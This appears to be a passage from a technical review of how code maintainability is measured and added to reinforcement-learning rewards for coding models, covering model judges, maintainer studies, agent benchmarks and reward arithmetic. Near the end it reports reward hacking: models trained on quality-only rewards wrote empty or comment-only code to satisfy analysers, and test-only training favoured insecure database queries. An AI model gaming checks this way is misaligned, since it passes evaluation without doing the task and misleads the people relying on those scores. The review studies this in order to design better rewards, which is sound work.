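A more informative figure is how often a measure ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one. The average expert did this 83 percent of the time and the machine-learning model 97 percent. Borg and colleagues argue that tools should above all find the minority of files that are unmaintainable. This seems right for a training reward, because a model learns little from a score that is high for nearly all code.

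### Model judges

A model judge receives the code and a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the judge usually answers with a number on a scale or with yes or no. Kadam used a scale from 1 to 5. A good rubric describes what each number means. For the postage function, a 1 might mean that changing the surcharge requires edits in several places, and a 5 that the surcharge rule appears once and is easy to find.

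With such a rubric, a judge could mark down both TANGLED and LOOKUP, whose faults are obvious to a reader. It could also rate LOOP as fine, even though LOOP resembles no reference. This flexibility is the main argument for using a judge, but it also lets factors unrelated to the code's quality affect the score.

Kadam collects several biases in model judges. General-purpose judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers written by the same model as the judge. In one study of code, no judge kept its scores stable when researchers gave variables new names or inserted comments, and having the judges write tests before scoring did not solve the problem. In another, hints in the prompt changed the verdict on identical code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier work that judges approximate human preferences on average, but that their verdicts depend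 on the choice of model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

Model judges can also have consistent biases. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much weight judges and developers give to each criterion. When rating code completions, GPT-5 mini and several specialised judges gave less weight than developers to how explicit and clear the code was. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave more weight than developers to explanations. Averaging repeated ratings from one judge would not remove such a bias, because it recurs in each rating.

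Researchers use length control against the preference for longer answers. In a simple version, they estimate from many ratings how much the score rises with each extra line, b, and then compute

adjusted score = score − b × (length − average length)

If b is 0.01 and a program is 50 lines longer than average, its score drops by 0.5. The correction assumes that length has no bearing on quality, which is only partly true of code. TANGLED is long because it repeats code. If long programs in the sample tend to get low ratings for that reason, b is negative, and the correction would raise TANGLED's score, offsetting part of the penalty for its repetition.

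### How well the scores agree with people

Kadam checked a length-controlled judge, Claude Opus 5.5, against human ratings of 440 programs written by four models. Kadam rated all of the programs from 1 to 5 before looking at any automated score. A second engineer rated 383 of them, and three more rated 114. None of the raters knew which technique had produced a program.

Two statistics summarise the agreement. Spearman's ρ compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Weighted κ compares the ratings themselves:

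κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

κ weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Comparison | Weighted κ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and author | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Second rater and author | 0.63 | 0.66 |
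| Judge and mean of both raters | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Three further engineers and mean of both raters | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Analyser's number of findings and author | not applicable | −0.81 |

The judge agreed with the author more closely than another engineer did, but this does not make it a better rater than a person. Averaging two people's ratings normally removes some noise and should improve agreement, but here agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The judge may share more of the taste of the author, who also designed the study. All the other raters were the author's colleagues, who may have similar ideas about good code. A second judge from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, also agreed well with the human ratings (ρ = 0.74), so the result does not depend on one model.

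The analyser's figure of −0.81 is negative because more findings went with lower ratings. It is surprisingly strong, given the problems with counting findings. This may be partly because the sample mixed weak and strong models with techniques designed to reduce findings, and large differences in quality are easier to rank than small ones. In GRPO, all programs in a group come from one model and one prompt, so a reward has to distinguish much smaller differences. Kadam's figures do not show how well either measure would do that.

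Other studies found much weaker agreement. Kadam cites CoReEval, a readability benchmark on which model judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java, below the 0.31 of an older formula-based model. For Python the correlation was 0.02.

People do not agree much about readability either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nine computer science students' ratings of 124 Java methods. The students' agreement with one another was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's α, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.40 when each student was compared with the median of the other eight, which smooths out individual quirks. One judge, Mistral Large, reached 0.28 against the median of all nine students. That score should be compared with the students' 0.40 rather than their 0.23, because both use medians. It is well below 0.40, though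 with so few methods the difference was not statistically significant.

Newer models did no better on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19, significantly below the students' 0.40. On methods the students disagreed about more, all three scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The benchmark's methods came from real projects and probably differ less in quality than Kadam's mixture of generated programs. Readability is also only one part of maintainability, and students may be a poor guide to what professional maintainers need.

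Two systems that combine several verdicts came close to the students or slightly exceeded them. CodeVisionary, in which several agents rate the code and then negotiate a score, reached 0.52. SE-Jury, which merges the results of different judging strategies, reached 0.46. Both used GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, so the method of judging seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model. Neither system was consistently better than a single judge on the study's other tasks, rating code summaries and commit messages.

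Such panels require many model calls, which is an obstacle to using them in training. The panel used by He and colleagues needed more than ten rounds of calls for each item. Each DeepSeek-R1 training step had 512 answers, so rating them all this way would take more than 5,000 calls.

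## What maintainers and later edits show about code that passed

Formulas, analysers and model judges score a program as it stands, but maintainability concerns what happens when someone changes it. Some researchers have tested maintainability more directly by asking the maintainers of real projects whether they would accept patches that had passed the tests. Others had coding agents build on earlier code and recorded how often the agents succeeded.

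### Whether maintainers would accept the code

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or a model, and asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should not reject a patch for lacking new tests.

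The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68 percent. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34 percent scores 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

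The 68 percent comes from only 47 patches, so with sampling error it could be roughly 55 to 81 percent, and the adjusted score of 50 percent could be 42 to 62 percent. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. But the gap appears in all three projects, and it is about as large when a patch needs to be only 80 percent of the way to acceptable.

Rejection does not always mean that code is hard to maintain. The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In the postage example, a careful reviewer would reject FLOOR because it does not solve the problem and TANGLED because its quality is poor.

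The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems.

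The human fixes in this sample were also small, changing about 17 lines on average. The average was more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work.

The company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the same question. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines held-out tests with a rubric written by the maintainers. The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions. Cognition also lists the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the patch stays within the task's scope.

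Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 percent, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The leading system on SWE-bench Verified reached 97 percent, far more than this, but the FrontierCode tasks are harder. A patch can fail on behaviour or on quality, so it is unclear from the score how much of the shortfall is due to poor maintainability. Newer models do seem to write better code. Kadam found that maintainability rose with capability across thirteen current models.

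### Extending the same program repeatedly

A maintainer who reviews a patch is still predicting how it will hold up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs across 36 problems with 196 steps in total, and measured the code after each step. At each step the agent receives a new specification and its program so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specification describes only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent cannot see the tests.

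One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program must rewrite much of it later.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overloaded functions:

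mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have a combined mass of 10 × 2 × √16 = 80. The program's erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, which is 160/240, or 0.67.

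Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns:

verbosity = (duplicated lines or lines that match a pattern) / all lines

TANGLED has an erosion of 0 because its complexity is only 4. Its verbosity is at least 0.55 if the duplicate detector counts blocks as short as three lines.

The researchers tested 15 models and compared their programs with the histories of 473 open-source Python repositories.

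| Measure | Agents' programs | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was therefore 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, the same fault as in TANGLED but on a larger scale.

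The levels are easier to compare than the rates, because a step in an agent's history is a new set of requirements, while a step in a repository's history is the interval between two sampled commits, which may cover a small fix or years of work. Some of the wasteful patterns counted in the verbosity score also came from agent-written code, which could bias the score against agents. But the growth in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which rose by 96 percent, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3 percent.

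High verbosity can also be a reasonable choice. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library, has a verbosity score of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each model family.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling three OpenAI models to avoid overlong functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. The instructions lowered erosion and verbosity at the start but generally did not slow the code's decline, although GPT 5.4's code improved from the first step to the last. The effect also depends on the measure. When Kadam added quality instructions to single requests, analysers reported more maintainability problems for every model.

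### Whether erosion predicts later failures

To test whether erosion makes code harder to extend, Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of a program with the agent's pass rate and cost on the next step.

| Measure of the current program | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
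| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next step will succeed and is only weakly related to that step's cost. Using other cut-offs or ways of counting size changed these results little. Line count predicts more than erosion, the measure designed to improve on it, as it did with the older complexity formulas. The correlation with line count may itself be inflated, because programs are longest at the late steps, which also have the most requirements.

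These results weaken the case for using erosion as a reward, at least if the aim is to help later agents. They are less informative about human maintainers, who may struggle with a 240-line function that an agent can read in a second.

### Building on agent-written code

A fairer test gives an agent the same task on two versions of the same code, which controls for the task's difficulty. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with CodeThread, a framework that draws on four benchmarks of repository work. They deleted the bodies of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept only rewritten versions that passed the existing tests and had not already solved the benchmark's issue. The same model then tried to solve that issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human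 code.

The four models, among them Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 45.2 to 32.0 percent, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Across all published counts, the gap was about 5 percentage points. It was larger for refactoring (8.2 points on average), which changes the structure of code, than for bug fixes (4.1 points).

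In 454 cases, the model solved the issue from only one of the two versions. It was the human version in 64.3 percent of these cases and the agent's version in the rest. The researchers ran each condition once, so many of these differences are probably luck, but luck alone would produce a roughly even split.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predict which version succeeds. In the next table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with success on the human version only. The first four rows measure how much higher the agent's version scores than the human version before work on the issue begins.

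| Feature of the agent's version | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| More lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Different input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |

None of the usual metrics helps. The last row covers functions that differ from the original in ways the existing tests missed, such as rejecting an input the original accepted or quietly returning a default value where the original raised an error. Success on the human version alone was also more likely on easier issues and when the follow-on edit to the agent's version was longer than the edit to the human version.

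Together, these features explain only a small part of the outcomes. A model judge examined 262 failures on agent-written code that differed from the original in more than style. It traced 54 (20.6 percent) to a difference introduced in the first step and judged 74.4 percent unrelated, so most of the gap has no known cause.

### When earlier tests already fail

CodeThread starts only from code that passes its tests, but in practice agents also leave mistakes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, included such mistakes in their benchmark, SWE-Maintain. It has 100 sequences, each with three real changes, from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing its own.

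Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own code, by 5.6 points on average. Both runs start from identical code on the first change, so comparing them there shows how much they differ by chance. That difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

The next table uses a stricter measure, which requires code to pass the tests for all earlier changes as well as those for the new one.

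| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole loss comes from cases in which the earlier code already failed. Part of it follows from how success is defined, because an agent that inherits a failure must repair it without being told about it. But even when inherited failures were not counted, agents in these cases solved the new task 7.6 points less often on their own code.

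In one example, the agent worked on a library that reads patch files. It first had to add a function that accepts text, and its code split the text in a way that dropped the line endings. It then had to let another part of the library accept text. It succeeded when building on the developers' code, but when building on its own code, it copied the faulty splitting and failed again.

Many of these inherited failures are tasks that the agent never solved. In 28 percent of them, it had produced no valid change at all. Such failures are a problem for a project that accepts the agent's work, but they have little to do with code that passed.

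### Untidy structure or broken behaviour

The postage example shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose the carrier introduces tracked delivery for 3 extra, and an agent writes a new function that returns postage(w) + 3. The right price for a 2.5 kg parcel is 12. If the function builds on TANGLED, it gives the right price, because the task doesn't require changing the repeated rule. If it builds on FLOOR, it returns 10, although the new line is correct. TANGLED causes trouble only when someone changes the surcharge.

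When agents maintain the code, the second explanation, broken behaviour, is better supported so far. SWE-Maintain supports it, and CodeThread partly does, because the one feature of the agent's earlier code that predicted failure was a behaviour change that the tests had missed.

The evidence that untidy structure does no harm is weaker than Pan and colleagues suggest. They conclude that agents' code is as good a starting point as the developers' own if it passes the earlier tests. Their data rule out all but a tiny disadvantage on the strict measure. But when only solving the new task counted, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −4.0 to +1.1, so a modest disadvantage remains possible. The changes in their study were also small, with a median of 17 lines, so the next agent had little inherited code to deal with. CodeThread's largest losses came on a benchmark with longer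 edits across several files.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether properties such as size and cognitive complexity predict when an agent's earlier change gets in the way. None did, but there were only 36 such cases. The interval for cognitive complexity ranges from roughly a tenfold decrease in the odds of failure to a fivefold increase, which is too wide to show whether complexity raises or lowers them.

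One of their examples shows that design can matter even when the tests pass. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code relied on the shared names, so 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. The example is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the later code came from a project that had grown around the developers' design. Any study that takes its follow-on tasks from real project histories has this bias.

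Both studies used only agents for the follow-on work, so they don't show how people would fare. METR's maintainers rejected some working patches for quality alone, which suggests that structure matters to human reviewers. Code also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five agents' contributions to real projects and reports that Claude Code's were the most deeply nested. The median share of comments among added lines was 7.6 percent for Claude Code and zero for both Codex and people.

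None of these studies isolates the effect of training on test rewards. They compare agents with people, or an agent's early code with its later code. Agents and people differ in many other ways, including the examples they learned from, the instructions they received and the chance to revise. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and give the resulting code to the same maintainers.

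### What each explanation implies for a reward

If broken behaviour is the main problem, developers should first improve the correctness part of the reward. They can keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change, or train on sequences of tasks so that an early mistake lowers later rewards. Such a reward would penalise FLOOR as soon as a test used a fraction of a kilogram. A complexity score would not distinguish FLOOR from REFERENCE, because both have the same complexity.

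If the problem is the code's structure, better tests are not enough, and the reward needs a term for code quality. The evidence gives little reason to build that term from cyclomatic complexity or erosion alone, since neither predicted whether the next agent would succeed. Maintainers' rubrics are closer to what human reviewers object to, but they take a lot of work to write.

A developer could also reward later success directly by having a second agent extend each program and crediting the first agent when the extension works. This would come close to the ISO standard's measures of modifiability, but it would be very noisy. Distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from a 55 percent one, about the size of the gap in CodeThread, takes roughly 1,600 attempts per version by the usual statistical standards. That may be practical for comparing two finished models, but not for scoring each of the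 hundreds of programs in a training step.

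## Adding a maintainability term to the reward

The success of later work on a program is too noisy a reward for training, so researchers score the code as it stands and combine that score with the test reward. How they combine the two determines whether a tidy program that fails can outscore an untidy one that works, and how strongly training favors code quality once a model solves most of its problems.

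This section compares the designs using three symbols. The correctness score c is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. The quality score q runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula, an analyser or a model judge. The developer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much quality counts.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a weighted sum:

r = c + λq

Masud and colleagues found that researchers often combine scores in a fixed weighted sum and rarely explain how they put the scores on the same scale.

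A correctness gate gives credit for quality only to programs that pass:

r = c × (1 + λq)

The survey's example is Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards a model for good reasoning only when the resulting program runs correctly.

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a program that passes every test and has no analyser findings, and 0 to any other program. Kadam trained two models with this reward.

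A staged design starts training with some of the scores in the reward and adds others later, for example once the model reaches a set level on the first ones.

The next table applies the first three designs to the postage programs. Suppose the developer has moved the two held-out tests into the reward, so LOOKUP and FLOOR now fail. The quality score is Radon's Maintainability Index divided by 100, except in the last column, which uses the Pylint findings. Only TANGLED has any Pylint findings.

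| Program | c | q | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 4 | Gate, λ = 4 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | 1 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 1 |
| LOOP | 1 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 1 |
| TANGLED | 1 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |
| FLOOR | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.28 | 0 | 0 |
| LOOKUP | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.28 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 4, the weighted sum ranks both wrong programs above TANGLED, which is correct.

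### When a weighted sum ranks wrong code above right code

Take a failing program with quality q_wrong and a passing one with quality q_right. Their rewards are λq_wrong and 1 + λq_right, so the failing program scores higher when

λ × (q_wrong − q_right) > 1

Two quality scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so a weight λ of 1 or less never ranks a failing program above a correct one. At exactly 1, the worst case is a tie between a failing program with a quality score of 1 and a correct program with a score of 0. FLOOR's quality score is 0.28 higher than TANGLED's, so FLOOR ranks above TANGLED once λ exceeds 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

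The sum cannot distinguish a nearly correct program from a useless one. FLOOR is one word away from the right answer, and a developer might rather fix it than maintain TANGLED, so there is a case for scoring FLOOR higher. But LOOKUP gets the same 3.28, as would any other failing program with an index of 82, including one that ignores the weight and always returns 5.

A reward that gives partial credit for tests reverses more easily. If c is the pass rate, the condition becomes

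λ × (q_wrong − q_right) > c_right − c_wrong

A program that fails one test in twenty loses 0.05 on correctness. If quality has a weight of 1, that program scores higher overall than a fully correct one when its quality score is more than 0.05 higher. *Option-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use unfamiliar software libraries, also gives partial credit for correctness. A program earns 0.7 if its output has the right type and 1.0 if it also passes automatically generated tests. It can also earn four bonuses of 0.1 each for qualities such as avoiding redundant code and not rewriting functions that the library already has. A program that gets only the type right but earns all four bonuses scores 0.7 + 0.4λ, where λ is the weight on quality. If λ is above 0.75, it beats a program that passes the tests but earns no bonuses.

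A correctness gate prevents these reversals if it requires a program to pass every test. Multiplying by the pass rate instead allows them again. With λ = 1, a program that passes 19 of 20 tests and has perfect quality would earn 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, while a correct program with a quality score of 0 would earn 1.

The all-or-nothing reward prevents reversals too, but it discards useful information. Suppose only one of sixteen programs solves a hard problem, and that program has one unused variable. All sixteen rewards are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. A gate would give the one working program an advantage of +3.87.

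### What GRPO does with the weight

GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, which changes what the weight means. If every program in a group passes, c is 1 for all of them and program i earns 1 + λq_i. Let m be the mean of the group's quality scores and s their standard deviation. The mean reward is 1 + λm, and the standard deviation of the rewards is λs. The advantage is therefore

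A_i = ((1 + λq_i) − (1 + λm)) / (λs) = (q_i − m) / s

The weight λ cancels out, so any positive value gives the same advantages, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that training software adds to the denominator. The correctness gate leads to the same formula because c is 1 throughout the group.

For example, suppose a group has two clean programs with a quality of 0.8 and two tangled ones with a quality of 0.5, and the developer has chosen a cautious weight of 0.1. If one program of each kind passes, the passing clean program gets an advantage of +1.03 and the passing tangled one gets +0.97, a difference of 0.06. If all four pass, the clean programs get +1 and the tangled ones get −1, a difference of 2, which would be the same even with a weight of 0.001.

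A small weight therefore has a small effect only on problems that the model sometimes fails. As training goes on and the model solves more of its problems every time, the quality score increasingly determines what it learns. This can be desirable, because a test reward has no effect on problems the model always solves. But it makes the accuracy of the quality score matter much more than the size of λ suggests. If four passing programs score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, even if the difference is only noise in a judge's rating.

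The quality score also makes weak tests more costly. Under the original three visible tests, all five postage programs pass, and the test reward alone gives each an advantage of 0. Adding the Maintainability Index with any weight gives these advantages:

| Program | Correct for every weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | yes | +0.71 |
| FLOOR | no | +0.71 |
| LOOKUP | no | +0.71 |
| LOOP | yes | −0.29 |
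| TANGLED | yes | −1.84 |

Training now discourages TANGLED, which it could not do with visible or held-out tests alone. But it also reinforces LOOKUP and FLOOR as strongly as the correct formula. A correctness gate does not help, because both programs pass the tests the gate uses.

Developers can restore the weight's effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. *Ockhamareto* (2026) gives this simpler version, in which the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward. When every program passes, the advantage is λ × (q_i − m), so halving λ halves the push towards quality.

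A gate guarantees that correct programs rank above wrong ones, but with a high weight λ, training can still make a correct program less likely. Suppose a group of eight programs has three clean ones that pass (q = 1), a tangled one that passes (q = 0) and four that fail. With λ = 4, the rewards are 5, 5, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2. The tangled program's reward is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. With λ = 1, the mean is 0.875 and the tangled program's reward is still 1, so its advantage is positive.

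### A quality score based on severity

Robeyns and Aitchison tested a weighted sum with GRPO. They built a library, codequal_analyzer, that runs Pylint, Radon, the type checker MyPy and several other tools, and adds checks of its own. Besides maintainability, it looks for problems with security, performance and reliability, so its score is broader than a maintainability score. The library gives each finding one of five levels of severity, and each level has a weight. If N_s is the number of findings at level s and w_s is that level's weight, then

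W = sum of w_s × N_s over the five levels

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

| Severity | Weight | Quality of a program with one such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Info | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Low | 1 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| High | 5 | 0.17 |
| Critical | 10 | 0.09 |

The score falls steeply with the first few findings and then levels off. The first low-severity finding lowers it by 0.50 and the tenth by less than 0.01, so fixing one problem in a program with many raises the score very little. The formula also doesn't divide by the length of the program, so it favours short programs. The models trained on this score did write shorter code on average, which the paper presents as an advantage because shorter answers cost less to generate.

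The full reward was

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

where format checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code and correctness is the share of tests passed. Dividing 0.5 by 0.3 gives a λ of about 1.67, which is above the safe limit of 1. A wrong program can therefore outscore a right one if its quality is more than 0.6 higher. Compare a function that does nothing useful but has no findings with a correct function that has one medium finding:

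useless program: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70

correct program: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.64

The useless program wins. This example only illustrates what the weights allow. Robeyns and Aitchison did not report that their models wrote such programs.

The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems. Standard benchmarks were too simple to show differences in code quality, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new problems, each with tests, an ideal solution and a deliberately poor program for the model to improve. One of these poor programs only needs to add up task priorities, but it also hashes every category name and logs each step to a file. The researchers also trained a control version of each model without the quality reward. The table shows the scores on held-out problems.

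| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality rose for all three models, as expected when the same tool supplies the reward and the measurement. Correctness rose clearly for Qwen and hardly changed for Llama, but it fell by 0.088 for OLMo, more than a quarter of its score. The paper's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness is therefore wrong for OLMo, the smallest and weakest of the three models. The loss is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a model that rarely passes the tests can raise its reward more easily by removing findings, but one case is not enough to confirm that explanation.

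The paper also lists total rewards, but these are hard to compare. OLMo's control total is listed as 0.410, although applying the published weights to its quality and correctness scores alone gives 0.487.

To check whether the models had only learned to raise the analyser's score without writing better code, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions by the two versions of Qwen, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which was of higher quality. People chose the quality-trained version's solution in 78.6 percent of 159 comparisons, with a 95 percent interval from 71.6 to 84.3 percent. This is good evidence that the score captures something people recognise as quality. However, the test included only the model whose correctness had improved most, and nobody had to modify the code.

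The published examples suggest which problems the reward fixed. In one, the quality-trained model left out an unused import and added type hints, which state what kinds of value a function takes and returns. In another, the control model's program built a long log text that nothing used. The quality-trained version dropped the log but computed an unused hash of the data. Both versions contained the same nested loop twice, which is TANGLED's main fault.

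### Type checks combined with tests

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar system, REAL, a little earlier. One of its two detectors looks for 18 types of security flaw, mostly by tracing whether unchecked user input can reach a dangerous operation such as a database query. The other checks maintainability with MyPy, which reports missing type hints and values of the wrong type. In the paper's example, a temperature-conversion function lacks a return type and tries to divide text by a number.

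The quality score is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The reward is

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

and a program that doesn't run gets −1. The paper's overview describes the two scores as averaged, which means α = 0.5, or λ = 1. With a pass rate, that still allows reversals. A program with no findings that passes half of the tests earns 0.75, while one that passes every test but lacks a type hint earns 0.50.

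Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the weight still controls how much the maintainability term counts. They trained for maintainability on 2,038 contest problems and held out another 519. They also trained versions with only one of the two rewards. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems for which the model's program met each condition.

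| Model | Reward used in training | Passes all tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (original model) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.5B | Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5B | Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
| 3B | None (original model) | 49.9 | 14.1 | 9.8 |
| 3B | Tests only | 56.1 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| 3B | Quality only | 46.6 | 93.8 | 44.3 |
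| 3B | Both | 55.5 | 92.7 | 52.4 |
| 7B | None (original model) | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 7B | Quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| 7B | Both | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The combined reward raised the share of programs that met both conditions from 10.8 to 62.0 percent for the largest model, without reducing correctness compared with training on tests alone. Fine-tuning the same model on clean example solutions reached 46.6 percent, and asking it for maintainable code reached 16.0 percent.

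In the paper's best-known finding, from early experiments on a security benchmark, a model trained with the quality reward alone learned to write empty code or only comments, in which the detector finds no problems. Kadam cites two similar results. Models in the PurpCode project learned that writing no code always counted as secure, and Skopin and Kotelnikov found that analyser penalties alone pushed small models towards shorter answers.

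Kadam concludes that quality-only rewards collapse to degenerate code. The table supports this only for the smallest model, whose pass rate fell from 19.7 to 4.4 percent while almost all of its programs satisfied MyPy. The two larger models lost only about 3 percentage points. One likely reason is that this detector rewards a complete program with type hints at least as much as an empty one, so a model that already writes complete programs can get the full reward by adding hints and gains nothing by deleting code. Collapse is a risk of a quality-only reward, but it depends on the model and on which way of satisfying the detector the model finds first.

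The "tests only" rows also help show whether a test reward makes code worse, since they compare copies of the same model trained with different rewards. The share of programs without MyPy findings fell by 4.5 points for the smallest model and changed by less than 1 point for the others. By this narrow measure, a test reward mostly leaves quality unchanged, which is also what we would expect from the GRPO formulas.

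Security, however, fell sharply after training on tests alone. On database tasks, the share of the 7B model's programs with no detected security flaws dropped from 88.2 percent to 5.9 percent. The smaller models also declined steeply. One possible explanation is that queries that paste in the user's text passed the tests slightly more often than safe ones, so training favoured them. A test reward can therefore seriously damage a quality it does not measure, although this example concerns security rather than maintainability.

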